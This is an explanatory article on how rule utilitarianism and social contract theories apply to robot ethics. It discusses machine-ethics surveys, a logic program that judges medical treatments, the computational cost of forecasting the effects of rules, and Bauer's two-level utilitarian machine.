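# Rule utilitarianism and social contract theory as frameworks for ethical behaviour in robots

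## What the two theories say and where they can enter a robot

Rule utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general adoption would produce the most well-being. Social contract theory is a family of views on which moral or political rules are justified if suitably placed people would agree to them. Philosophers developed both theories for human societies, and researchers in machine ethics have since applied them to robots. This field tries to build artificial moral agents, which are machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Other writers have used the two theories to argue about how the law should treat robots.

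Both theories concern rules, and every robot follows rules of some sort, so the theories look better suited to robots than they are. A programmer can give a robot the rule "keep to the booking" without holding any moral theory, and two programmers with opposed theories can write the same line of code. So for any given robot, it helps to know which theory is being applied, and where.

### Act and rule utilitarianism

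Utilitarians measure everything by total well-being, and they count a benefit of a given size the same whoever receives it. For act utilitarians, the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being in the case at hand. Rule utilitarians use total well-being to choose rules, and then judge acts by those rules.

Suppose Ana has promised to spend Saturday helping her neighbour move house. That morning a stranger also asks for help. Helping the stranger would produce 11 units of good, after subtracting the neighbour's disappointment, while keeping the promise would produce 10. An act utilitarian would conclude that Ana should help the stranger, because that does more good. A rule utilitarian compares the rules that people might adopt about promises. If everyone broke promises whenever they found a slightly better use of the day, the neighbour could hardly rely on Ana's promise and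 would hire movers anyway. A rule that allows people to break promises only in something like an emergency does more good across all the cases it governs, so a rule utilitarian would conclude that Ana should help her neighbour.

Most people share that verdict, which is part of the theory's appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), an entry by the philosopher Brad Hooker, lists promise-breaking among the acts that can be wrong even when they do slightly more good. (Rule consequentialism is the wider view that lets goods other than well-being count. The arguments about rules are much the same.)

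Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, put the contrast into formulas. For act consequentialism, the best act $a^*$ is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(c \mid a)}[v(c)]$$

where $A$ is the set of available acts, $p(c \mid a)$ is the probability that consequences $c$ follow from act $a$, and $v$ is the value of those consequences. For rule consequentialism they maximise over policies instead. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state of the world $s$ a probability for every act, and the best policy is

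$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, $t$ counts moments of time and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the future counts. With a finite set of states this is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. An engineer who meets rule utilitarianism in this form will find it familiar.

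But the formula leaves out two things that are very important to rule utilitarians. It contains one policy and one sequence of acts, and treats everyone else as part of how the world changes, whereas rule utilitarianism is about what happens when a whole population adopts a rule. It also does not penalize complexity. A policy can contain a separate instruction for every state, in which case the best policy picks the best act each time. This is roughly the collapse objection, according to which the best rules would admit every useful exception and so give the same verdicts as act utilitarianism.

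Rule utilitarians have revised the theory several times in response to this sort of problem. Early versions, including the American philosopher Richard Brandt's in 1959, picked the rules that would do the most good if people complied with them. But accepting a rule has effects beyond compliance, since people also feel safer, make plans and are deterred from some actions. Later versions therefore count all the consequences of accepting a rule, and Brandt and Hooker added the internalization cost, which is the burden of getting agents to learn, accept and be motivated by the rule.

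A small calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how counting the teaching of a code can change which code is best. A simple code A is worth $n$ once people accept it, and a more complicated and demanding code B is worth $n + 5$. Teaching A subtracts 1 and teaching B subtracts 7, so A ends up worth $n - 1$ and B only $n - 2$. To decide how much teaching subtracts, Hooker imagines new generations of children, who start out partial to themselves and a few others and for whom every additional rule takes effort. He leaves out the difficulty of talking adults out of their present code, because counting it would protect a sexist code merely because people already hold it. Neither assumption about children is true of a machine that receives its rules as software, though both remain true of the people who have to understand the machine and live with it.

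Rule utilitarians have to decide how many people to imagine accepting the rules. If everyone accepts them and complies, rules about punishment are a burden with no benefit, so the ideal code would contain none. Hooker assumes acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation, which he puts at around 90 per cent. He concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary but defends it as a compromise, close enough to 100 to keep the ideal of a shared morality and low enough to leave a need for rules about wrongdoers. Michael Ridge would rather assess a code across the whole range of acceptance rates. Holly Smith argues that the figure by itself settles little, because the amount of conflict to manage also depends on how often the other 10 per cent's codes clash with the majority's. Some recent writers drop the percentage and choose the code that would be best to teach everyone, knowing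 that the teaching will partly fail. This matters for robots because a robot that follows an ideal code will usually work among people who follow something else.

### Three forms of the social contract

Contract theorists start instead from the worry that a rule may do a lot of good in total and still be impossible to justify to the person it burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* quotes David Gauthier, who holds that a useful theory of morals must show that its duties are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason". What counts as endorsement depends on who is agreeing and under what conditions.

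**Bargaining for advantage.** Contractarianism, the branch that runs from Thomas Hobbes to Gauthier, assumes self-interested parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians doubt that divine will or an ideal of human nature can ground morality, and turn to mutual agreement instead. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in fear of each other, and that each would be better off if all submitted to a sovereign who enforces agreements. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to rely less on a sovereign. It argues that rational bargainers would accept moral constraints because each expects to gain by them, and would have reason to keep to them afterwards. On this view, Ana's promise is binding because she, too, needs to rely on other people's promises. What a party gets from such a bargain depends on what it would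 have without one, so someone with little to offer is in a weak position.

**Choice in the original position.** John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), removed the influence of bargaining power by imagining people who choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, sex, race, talents or idea of a good life. Nobody in this original position can tailor the principles to favour himself, and Rawls held that principles chosen in a fair situation are themselves fair. He argued that the parties would first secure equal basic liberties, and would then allow inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all and benefit the worst-off. His argument relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, while the economist John Harsanyi used a similar veil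 to reach utilitarianism. Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of a society, so anyone who puts passengers and pedestrians behind the veil to choose the settings of a car is extending his theory and needs to justify doing so.

**Rules nobody could reasonably reject.** In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the parties know exactly who they are. In the definition that Card and Smith quote, an act is wrong if it would violate principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". To test a principle, one compares the strongest objection anyone has to it with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Ana's neighbour could reasonably reject a principle that lets people break promises for any slight gain, since she has arranged her day around the promise and the gain to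 anyone else is small.

Ana should keep her promise under all of these views and under rule utilitarianism, but the theories differ over whether benefits and burdens can be added up across people. Suppose a rule would save a million people a minute each but cause one person to break an arm. A utilitarian adds up the minutes, and with enough people the total outweighs the broken arm. On Scanlon's view, objections must be compared one person at a time. The person with the broken arm has a stronger objection than any one of the people who would otherwise have to wait, so that person can reasonably reject the rule. Some philosophers think the two theories nevertheless converge. Derek Parfit argued that the rules everyone has sufficient reason to will are those whose universal acceptance would have the best consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy (2013) holds that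 nobody could reasonably reject a code if her burdens under it are less than the total burdens that any other code would put on others. But this assumes that burdens can be added up across people, which is what the theories disagree about.

### What makes an act right, and how an agent decides

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right. A decision procedure is the process an agent uses to choose an act. A good criterion can be useless as a procedure. For example, "buy the shares that will rise" is a good criterion of a sound investment, but it doesn't help an investor choose which shares to buy.

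Nearly all act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best results, yet they advise people to decide by ordinary rules about lying, stealing and promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons for this advice. People often do not know what effects their acts will have. Finding out may take more time and effort than the decision is worth. People also make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. And if everyone knew that everyone else was calculating the results of each act, people might stop trusting each other. Harsanyi expected trust to break down in this way, but Peter Singer and David Lewis did not.

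An agent can therefore follow useful rules without being a rule utilitarian, who also believes that the rules determine what is right. According to rule utilitarianism, Ana would act wrongly by breaking her promise even if she had calculated perfectly and the extra unit of good was certain.

The four reasons do not apply equally strongly to robots. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, think that machines may surpass people at working out consequences. On temptation, the philosopher James Moor, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), sees no reason why a robot must be built with a base nature that it has to overcome. These points weaken the arguments from haste and bias, but they don't address missing information. Trust may be an even greater worry with robots, since a machine that recomputes everything at each step is hard for bystanders to predict.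 Alaieri and Vellino argue that before people can trust a robot, they will need to know which ethical principles it applies and be able to predict how it applies them.

The distinction also makes it hard to tell which theory a machine is built on. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that a rule-utilitarian system can look very much like a deontological one, which is built on duties that hold whatever the results. Both check an action against a list of rules. They differ in why those rules were chosen, and the code may not include the reason.

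### The robot's reasoning, the designer's choice and the law

A hospital delivery robot has accepted a booking to bring supplies to one ward at four o'clock. At five to four another ward calls, and going there instead would do slightly more good. The case is like Ana's Saturday. There are three points at which a moral theory can affect what happens.

A theory can enter the robot's own reasoning. The robot then has some representation of the theory, such as a procedure that compares the expected effects of different booking rules, and runs it to reach a decision. Alaieri and Vellino divide a robot's decision into five stages: getting information, analysing it, generating alternatives, selecting one, and acting. They place the ethical theory in the selection stage.

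Rule utilitarianism can guide the designer's choice of behaviour without the robot doing any of the reasoning itself. For example, an engineer might consider what would happen if hospital robots dropped bookings for small gains, conclude that nurses would stop relying on them, and program the robot to keep every booking unless an emergency code comes in.

A theory can also enter through the law. A legislature or regulator requires all such robots to honour bookings, perhaps because this does the most good, or perhaps because no ward could reasonably object. The manufacturer may not care which of these reasons is behind the requirement.

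Card and Smith describe similar levels of decision-making about loans. A person decides whether to lend to a relative, a bank executive writes a lending policy, and a legislator decides which policies banks may have. The person can mostly consider immediate effects, but the legislator has to foresee how banks will pursue their own interests while keeping to the letter of the law. Robot makers can respond to laws in the same way.

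Where a theory enters a robot affects what the robot must be able to do. Alaieri and Vellino suggest that a robot able to look ahead and evaluate outcomes suits utilitarian principles, and that one able only to obey rules may suit a deontological approach. This overlooks rule utilitarianism, since a robot with no foresight can follow rules that designers or legislators chose by forecasting their consequences. The point of entry also affects who is responsible. Where designers write the rules, Alaieri and Vellino hold them responsible for those rules, along with owners who know what the rules are. Where the robot has learned its rules from experience, they assign more of the responsibility to the robot, though other philosophers they cite hold only people responsible.

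Moor supplies the usual vocabulary for the first two places. His typology has four kinds of ethical agent:

- An *ethical impact agent* has effects that matter morally, intended or not. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and limits withdrawals is one.
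- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The hospital robot with the hard-wired booking rule is an implicit ethical agent, and the one that evaluates booking rules for itself is an explicit one. A law can bind either kind. Moor adds that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. For example, a robot that follows the rule "keep bookings unless there is an emergency" does some ethical interpretation when it decides whether a nurse's call is an emergency, but it does not assess whether the rule is a good one. Moor's categories sort machines by their inner workings, so it is unclear how useful they are to a regulator who cares about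 harm. Czyszczoń (2025) takes up that question in light of the European Union's AI Act.

### What information each theory needs

| View | What someone applying it has to know |
|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | The acts available now, and the likely effect of each on everyone's well-being |
| Rule utilitarianism | The candidate rules, the likely effects if most agents adopted each one, and the cost of getting it adopted |
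| Contractarianism (Hobbes, Gauthier) | Who the parties are, what each wants, and what each would have without an agreement |
| The original position (Rawls) | The positions a person might occupy under each principle, and how well people in each would fare |
| Contractualism (Scanlon) | The burdens each principle puts on each person affected, and the burdens the alternatives would put on others |

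Rule utilitarianism requires a forecast of what would happen if a rule were generally followed. A hospital robot can record what happened after it kept a booking, but it cannot observe what happens when every hospital robot keeps every booking unless they all already do. Someone therefore has to simulate that situation or reason about it in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard that requires only expected good, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a justified estimate of its probability and adding the products. It acknowledges that these estimates will often be impressionistic. When two codes have equal expected good, it recommends the one closer to conventional morality, because large social changes tend to bring unexpected harm. That is sensible advice for human societies, but robots have little conventional morality of their own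 to fall back on.

Contract theories first need a list of parties, and their results depend heavily on who compiles it. If the parties to the booking rule are the two wards, the patient in the corridor whose bed the robot has to get past has no say. These theories also require some measure of how well people's lives go. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of ethical principles in computer science, found that every principle they examined, including the duty-based ones, needed a definition of welfare before anyone could apply it. A contract theory that looks for the worst-off position needs only a ranking of people, whereas a utilitarian sum requires the size of every gain and loss on a common scale. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can make such comparisons fairly with present methods.

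### How machine ethics has classified its systems

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most useful count of the ethical machines researchers had designed by 2020. They searched eight databases, followed up related papers, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist assigned each one to a type of ethical theory. The survey included only systems that were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables in Moor's sense, but it accepted unbuilt systems if they were described in enough detail to implement.

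Their table puts 15 papers under deontology, 9 under consequentialism and 2 under particularism, the view that general principles cannot do justice to individual situations. Another 12 are hybrids of two or more theories, 4 leave the choice of theory to the user, and 8 are ambiguous. (These add up to 50 because one paper describes two systems.) No system used virtue ethics alone. They sent their classification to 45 of the researchers concerned. Of the 18 who replied, 6 agreed with it and 12 proposed changes or further citations, mostly minor, so the boundaries between the categories are not sharp.

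Some of these systems date from the 1990s and early 2000s, yet Moor wrote in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in 2009 that sophisticated explicit ethical robots existed only in fiction. Moor's standard was higher than the survey's. A program that ranks a handful of options by a fixed formula meets the survey's standard, but Moor wanted judgement across a wide variety of situations.

The table has no row for either theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues define act and rule utilitarianism but then drop the distinction because, they say, nearly all the consequentialist machines were act-utilitarian. They have no category for social contract theory, and they remark that the Pareto principle (roughly, that a change is an improvement if someone gains and no one loses), a staple of bargaining theories, is strictly speaking not a moral theory. The count therefore shows that rule-utilitarian machines were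 rare, but not how rare, and it doesn't measure how common contract-based machines were.

Woodgate and Ajmeri's later review covers 60 papers from searches in 2021 and 2022, and it does give maximin its own entry. But it sorts the principles that computer scientists discuss and apply, and many of its papers describe no machine, so its figures do not update the 2020 count. Both reviews also predate most work on robots that use a language model to take their rules in ordinary language. Anyone looking for rule utilitarianism among the older systems has to search the other categories. For example, the 2020 survey lists a 2017 logic program by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia as a hybrid of duties and consequences.

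## A logic program that judges treatments by rule utilitarianism

The logic program that the 2020 survey classed as a hybrid contains one of the few explicit encodings of rule utilitarianism in machine ethics. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) wrote eight moral tests in one programming language and applied them all to the same medical decision. Five of the tests are based on consequences, including one for act utilitarianism and one for rule utilitarianism. The others are a ban on killing, Kant's rule against using people merely as means, and the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes allows harm as a side effect but never as a means to a good end. The agent is a simulated doctor, and the system does not control a robot. The program sorts the doctor's options into permissible and impermissible but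 does not choose among the permissible ones.

### From events to verdicts

Berreby and colleagues used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that fit them all. A rule can also draw a conclusion because something can't be proved, so the program can treat every act as permissible unless it can prove the act impermissible.

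The program has four models. The action model describes the situation and what each event requires and changes, and it simulates each available act separately. The causal model works out which later events are consequences of the act. These two models contain no ethics. The model of the Good marks the consequences as good or bad and gives them weights, and the model of the Right uses the weights, or a list of duties, to label each act permissible or impermissible. Because the models are separate, a designer can replace the theory of what is good without changing the other models.

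To weigh an effect, the program multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for the group they belong to and a weight for the value at stake. The designer sets both weights, and might count children more than adults, for example, or the right to life more than the right to property. An event's weight is the total weight of its good effects minus the total weight of its bad ones. The weight of an act, $W(a)$, is the sum of the weights of the events it causes.

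The act-utilitarian clause forbids an act if some other available act has a greater weight. The rule-utilitarian clauses add up the weights of all the acts that fall under a rule, and forbid every one of those acts if the total is negative. For a rule $r$,

$$W(r) = \sum_{a \in r} W(a), \qquad \text{and every } a \in r \text{ is impermissible if } W(r) < 0.$$

If an act falls under two rules, one negative total is enough to forbid it. An act that falls under no rule is permissible.

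### Three treatments and one rule

The doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with, and simulates giving each one to 100 patients. Helpfulness is the only value. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. Every patient counts equally, so a treatment's weight is the number of patients it cures minus the number it kills. The table also shows the verdicts of a plain cost-benefit test, another of the eight, which forbids any act with a negative weight.

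| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Weight | Cost-benefit test | Act utilitarianism | Rule utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | +5 | permits | forbids | permits |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | +20 | permits | permits | permits |

Berreby and colleagues place all three treatments under one rule, "uncertain cures". The rule's total is −5 + 5 + 20 = +20, so the program permits all three. It permits even Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures, because the gains from Gamma outweigh the losses from Alpha.

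Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures require organ transplants from the 30 patients who died. This does not affect either utilitarian test, since both depend only on totals. The double-effect test forbids Gamma because the deaths are a means to the cures, and it forbids Alpha because Alpha does more harm than good, which leaves only Beta.

Berreby and colleagues also ran the case with a model of the Good based on the right to life. Under their definition, any event that involves people and does not violate a right counts as good, so patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged count in its favour. The weights become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. This reverses the act-utilitarian ranking, although the same patients live and die as before. The total for "uncertain cures" rises to 150, so rule utilitarianism still permits everything.

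### The description of the act decides the verdict

The program does not work out for itself that the three treatments belong together. A programmer wrote a line stating that each is an instance of "uncertain cures", and could have written something else. With the original weights, there are five ways to sort the treatments into rules:

| Rules | Totals | Treatments the program forbids |
|---|---|---|
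| Alpha, Beta and Gamma together | +20 | none |
| Alpha and Beta together; Gamma alone | 0; +20 | none |
| Alpha and Gamma together; Beta alone | +15; +5 | none |
| Beta and Gamma together; Alpha alone | +25; −5 | Alpha |
| Each treatment alone | −5; +5; +20 | Alpha |

The medical facts are the same in every row. If each treatment is its own rule, the program forbids Alpha and its verdicts match those of the cost-benefit test. Several of these groupings have reasonable-sounding descriptions. For example, Alpha and Beta are the treatments that need no transplants, and Beta and Gamma are the ones that cure more people than they kill. Adding acts can also change the verdict. If the programmer listed a fourth uncertain cure with a weight of −30, the total would fall to −10 and the program would forbid Gamma, although nothing about Gamma had changed.

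This is awkward for Berreby and colleagues, who wanted to shift the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself". They criticise an earlier logic program by Pereira and Saptawijaya because the programmer had to state directly whether an act ended in intentional killing. Their own program improves on this by inferring the deaths from a chain of causes. But the programmer still has to state which rule each act falls under, and in the rule-utilitarian test this can determine the verdict.

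Berreby and colleagues quote John Hospers, who judges an act by the consequences of adopting "the rule under which this act falls". But every act falls under many rules, a problem philosophers faced before programmers did. If Ana leaves her neighbour to help a stranger, her act can be described as breaking a promise, breaking a promise in order to help someone, or breaking a promise on a Saturday. These practices would have different effects if everyone adopted them.

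*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses a well-known legal example to show how a description can fail. A rule bans vehicles from a park to protect pedestrians, and an ambulance needs to drive in to collect an injured person. The ambulance is a vehicle, but whoever made the rule was not thinking of ambulances. Szabo and Modgil conclude that a machine that weighs several moral theories should give rule utilitarianism less weight in novel situations. The machine would then need to recognise that a situation is novel, which again depends on how it describes the situation.

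Rule utilitarians can avoid part of the problem by comparing whole codes of rules, as Hooker does. They then don't need to find the one rule that an act falls under, because the best code determines which features of an act matter. If a code that separates Alpha from Gamma would do more good than one that groups them together, that is a reason to separate them, whatever the programmer prefers. But somebody still has to write the candidate codes, and a code that divides acts more finely is more vulnerable to the collapse objection.

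### Omissions in the code and in the theory

The program cannot use this answer, because it never compares one rule with another. It compares each rule's total with zero, which tests whether doing all the acts under the rule is better than doing none of them. It also leaves out everyone else's behaviour. The example has one doctor, who performs one act in each simulation.

Berreby and colleagues describe both the search for the best rule and the assumption that most agents follow it, but their code omits them. They also list rule utilitarianism among the theories that compare options and choose the best, which their clauses do not do. Their programming language could support both additions. Each act in a simulation already includes the name of the agent who performs it, so a programmer could add more doctors, and Berreby and colleagues mention multi-agent systems as future work. A smaller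 defect in the printed code is that the clause that collects the weights records the rule and the weight but not the act, so the program would count two acts of equal weight under the same rule only once. This does not affect the results for the three treatments because their weights all differ.

Adding a comparison of totals would not be enough. If the program kept the rule with the highest total, it would choose "give Beta or Gamma", at +25, over "give Gamma", at +20. But each patient receives only one treatment. For every 100 patients, Gamma alone gives a net gain of 20 lives, while dividing the patients equally between Beta and Gamma gives 12.5. To compare the rules properly, the program needs data on how often doctors would use each treatment if they all adopted the rule. The original verdict also depends on these frequencies. If doctors used Alpha six times as often as each of the others,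 the total for "uncertain cures" would be −30 + 5 + 20 = −5, and the program ought to forbid all three.

Ignoring other people is an even bigger problem in a case like the hospital robot's booking. Each time a robot drops a booking to do something slightly more useful, the act has a positive weight, provided that nurses still rely on bookings. The program would add up these positive weights and permit the practice. No single act's weight includes the nurses' loss of trust, so the program gives the wrong answer in the kind of case that makes rule utilitarianism attractive.

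The theory does leave one thing open. It specifies which forecast matters, but not how anyone is to make it.

### The cost of forecasting what a rule will do

The philosopher Stenseke (2023) uses complexity theory in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* to examine how hard such forecasts are. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

If a machine already knows the value of every act, finding the best of $n$ acts takes time proportional to $n$. Choosing a combination of acts is harder, because there are $2^n - 1$ combinations, and more if the order matters. Four acts give 15 combinations, or 64 ordered sequences. The number of ways to group treatments into rules also grows quickly, from five for three treatments to 115,975 for ten.

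Usually the machine doesn't know these values and has to predict them. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. Stenseke cites proofs that calculating probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, even approximately. Computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a manageable time. Networks with a simple structure, such as a single chain of causes, are much easier. The medical example is easy because each treatment leads to cures and deaths within a few steps.

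Choosing rules for a whole population is harder still, because the effects of one agent's acts depend on what the others do. Stenseke considers equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard and also hard to approximate. This result applies better to people than to robots, since people may abandon a rule that disadvantages them, whereas a manufacturer can program a whole fleet to follow it. But the problem is still hard when agents share goals. Stenseke also cites 2002 work by Bernstein and colleagues on agents that cooperate but have different information, such as delivery robots that each see only their own corridor. Finding the best joint plan for such agents is at least as hard as any problem in a class that includes all of NP and more.

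These results are about worst cases, and Stenseke deals mainly with exact solutions, so an engineer who wants a good booking rule can still simulate a dozen candidates and pick the best. The results don't count against rule utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, but they weaken the argument that rules make ethics easy to compute. Looking up a rule takes little time, but somebody has to find and justify the rule first. Stenseke uses "optimistic conservatism" to mean skipping that step and trusting a rule because it has worked so far.

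There can still be good reasons to do the work in advance. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. With little time and computing power, it predicts that the blockade will last, and saves the insulin. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. Designers who choose a rule beforehand have more time to think, but they know less about the particular emergency.

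### Later programs that choose rules by their results

In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Stenseke and Balkenius tested an algorithm they describe as inspired by rule utilitarianism. The agent faces ten situations, each with several possible acts. Each act has a value between −40 and +40, which the agent does not know at first. It tries every act in a situation and stores the best one as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". Over 300 decisions, the algorithm reached the same optimal choices as one that compared all the acts every time, but used one-twentieth of the computing resources.

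The saving is real, but the agent chooses each rule by comparing individual acts, and no other agents share its environment. It behaves like an act utilitarian that remembers what it has learned. It also learns what an act does by performing it, which would be unacceptable if the acts were treatments that could kill patients. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this kind of exploration only where no act has devastating results.

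A more recent system does compare rules by their effects on a group, although its designers do not call it rule-utilitarian. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for the written rules that work best when a whole group of simulated agents shares them. Six agents, all run by a language model, gather wood, stone and gems on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. They belong to two teams, each with a project to complete. Every ten turns the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least, so agents have a reason to sabotage each other. Kumar and colleagues score the outcome as

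$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is the share of the projects completed, $V$ is the share of agents still alive at the end and $C$ is the frequency of aggressive acts. A language model proposes changes to the rules, the simulation runs again, and the search keeps the rules with the highest average score. The best set found in 30 rounds scored 0.556. Rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules that the language model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote for the task scored 0.332. Rules that encouraged sabotage scored 0. One of the winning rules told agents to deposit whatever they were carrying before they did anything else.

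This is much closer to rule utilitarianism than the 2017 clauses are, because each set of rules is scored by what happens when all the agents follow it and respond to one another. However, the score measures something narrower than well-being. Four of the six agents are certain to be removed, and the survival rate was the same for every set of rules except the one that encouraged sabotage, so nearly all of the winner's advantage came from completing more of the projects. The search also ran each candidate only twice, so chance may have eliminated some better rules. And because Kumar and colleagues simply gave the rules to every agent, the scores do not show how well the same rules would work among agents who follow different ones.

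## A robot with fixed rules and a utility calculator

A designer who writes a robot's rules cannot foresee every situation the robot will meet. In 2018 the philosopher William Bauer proposed a machine that follows established moral rules in ordinary cases. When no rule covers a situation, it uses a utility calculator, a program that works out which available act would produce the most happiness. Bauer took the idea from R. M. Hare, a British philosopher who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people use everyday rules about things like lying, stealing and promising. At the critical level, they apply the principle of utility directly, to justify those rules and resolve dilemmas the rules don't cover.

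Hare's criterion of rightness is act-utilitarian, and the everyday rules are part of his decision procedure. Bauer calls his machine rule-based, but he also lets the principle of utility override the rules. So the machine is not strictly rule-utilitarian, although it would obey rules most of the time.

### When the machine leaves its rules

Take the hospital delivery robot again, with its four o'clock booking. On Bauer's design it would decide as follows:

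1. The robot looks for rules that cover the situation. Some are specific to hospitals and others are general.
2. If the rules settle what to do, the robot follows them and the calculator does not run.
3. If no rule applies, or the rules conflict, the robot checks whether it has enough time and information to calculate.
4. If it has, the calculator picks the act that produces the most happiness.
5. The robot uses the result to build up its rules for the future.

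Lucas and Comstock reversed the order in a two-level machine they proposed in 2015 with medical robots in mind. It would calculate utility whenever it had time and fall back on rules when it did not.

| Situation | Bauer | Lucas and Comstock |
|---|---|---|
| A rule settles the case, and there is time to calculate | follow the rule | calculate |
| A rule settles the case, and there is no time | follow the rule | follow the rule |
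| No rule settles the case, and there is time | calculate | calculate |
| No rule settles the case, and there is no time | needs a default, such as stopping | needs a default, such as stopping |

The designs differ only when a rule already settles the case and the robot has time to calculate anyway. The booking is such a case. Bauer's robot goes to the first ward, while Lucas and Comstock's works out whether to go to the second. (Their calculator looks for gains that make nobody unhappy, which would sometimes protect the first ward.)

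Bauer's reason for having rules doesn't fit well with putting them first. He finds plausible a reading of Hare on which rules save time, and an agent with enough time, complete information and no bias ought to calculate. A faster processor would then be a reason to switch to Lucas and Comstock's order. Szabo and Modgil cite Bauer on the saving in computation and add that shared rules help agents coordinate. This is a better reason for putting the rules first, because it still holds when processors get faster.

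The last step also has a problem. Suppose the robot has no rule about bookings and calculates that going to the second ward would do one more unit of good. It goes there and stores the rule "leave a booking for a slightly better use". The new rule covers every afternoon, although the robot only calculated the effects for one. Like the medical logic program, the calculator has left out the nurses' loss of trust. To include it, the calculator would have to compare the effects of the whole fleet following each rule.

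Even a calculation about a single act needs a lot of information. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, lists the available acts, the possible consequences of each, the value of each consequence and its probability. In his example, an act has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3, so its expected value is

$$0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 3 = 0.2.$$

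Gathering information for a decision can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Hooker imagines a man who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses 45 minutes every working day because he has to walk. A robot does the arithmetic faster, but it still has to interrupt a nurse to find out how urgent a delivery is.

Designers can make the utility calculation manageable by limiting what the robot has to evaluate. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a simulated rescue agent that may leave its assigned task to pick up another victim. It considers this only when its next step is a movement and it has room to carry someone else. It then projects the state in which it has reached the victim and picked them up, and changes its plan if overall utility would be higher. The agent therefore evaluates one detour at a time, whereas a hospital robot without a rule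 might have dozens of options to compare.

### Rules in place of virtues

Bauer presented his machine as an alternative to Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's, which was based on virtue ethics. Their agent would learn from examples of good conduct, much as a machine-learning system learns to recognise patterns, until it had stable dispositions to act well. Howard and Muntean allow the agent to have rules but give the rules little importance.

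Bauer replies that a virtue can take the form of a rule to respond to a certain stimulus, in certain conditions, with a certain action. He quotes Hooker's view that to accept a code of rules is just to have a conscience of a certain shape. A machine with enough good rules would then have something like a character, which would develop as the calculator added more rules. Bauer concludes that his machine captures the most important features of the virtuous agent, and it also has a procedure for cases the rules do not cover.

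In *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (artificial moral agent), Serafimova (2022) finds problems in both models and traces them to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning. She pays special attention to arguments by analogy from human morality to machines. Bauer's argument about character is open to this criticism. For Hooker, accepting a rule includes being motivated by it and reacting emotionally when people break it. A line of code that makes a robot brake involves neither. The robot still brakes, so the criticism doesn't defeat the design, but it weakens one of Bauer's reasons for preferring it.

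Bauer returned to the proposal in 2020, in a commentary on Vivek Nallur's survey of attempts to implement ethics in machines. Nallur had concluded that none of the attempts was robust enough, because the same machine must handle different contexts. Bauer's solution is to give machines general principles as well as rules for their own domain. Nallur also recommended building machines with different ethical standards and letting them compete. Bauer liked the idea but pointed out that somebody has to decide what counts as winning, such as saving the most lives, respecting rights most consistently or matching public opinion.

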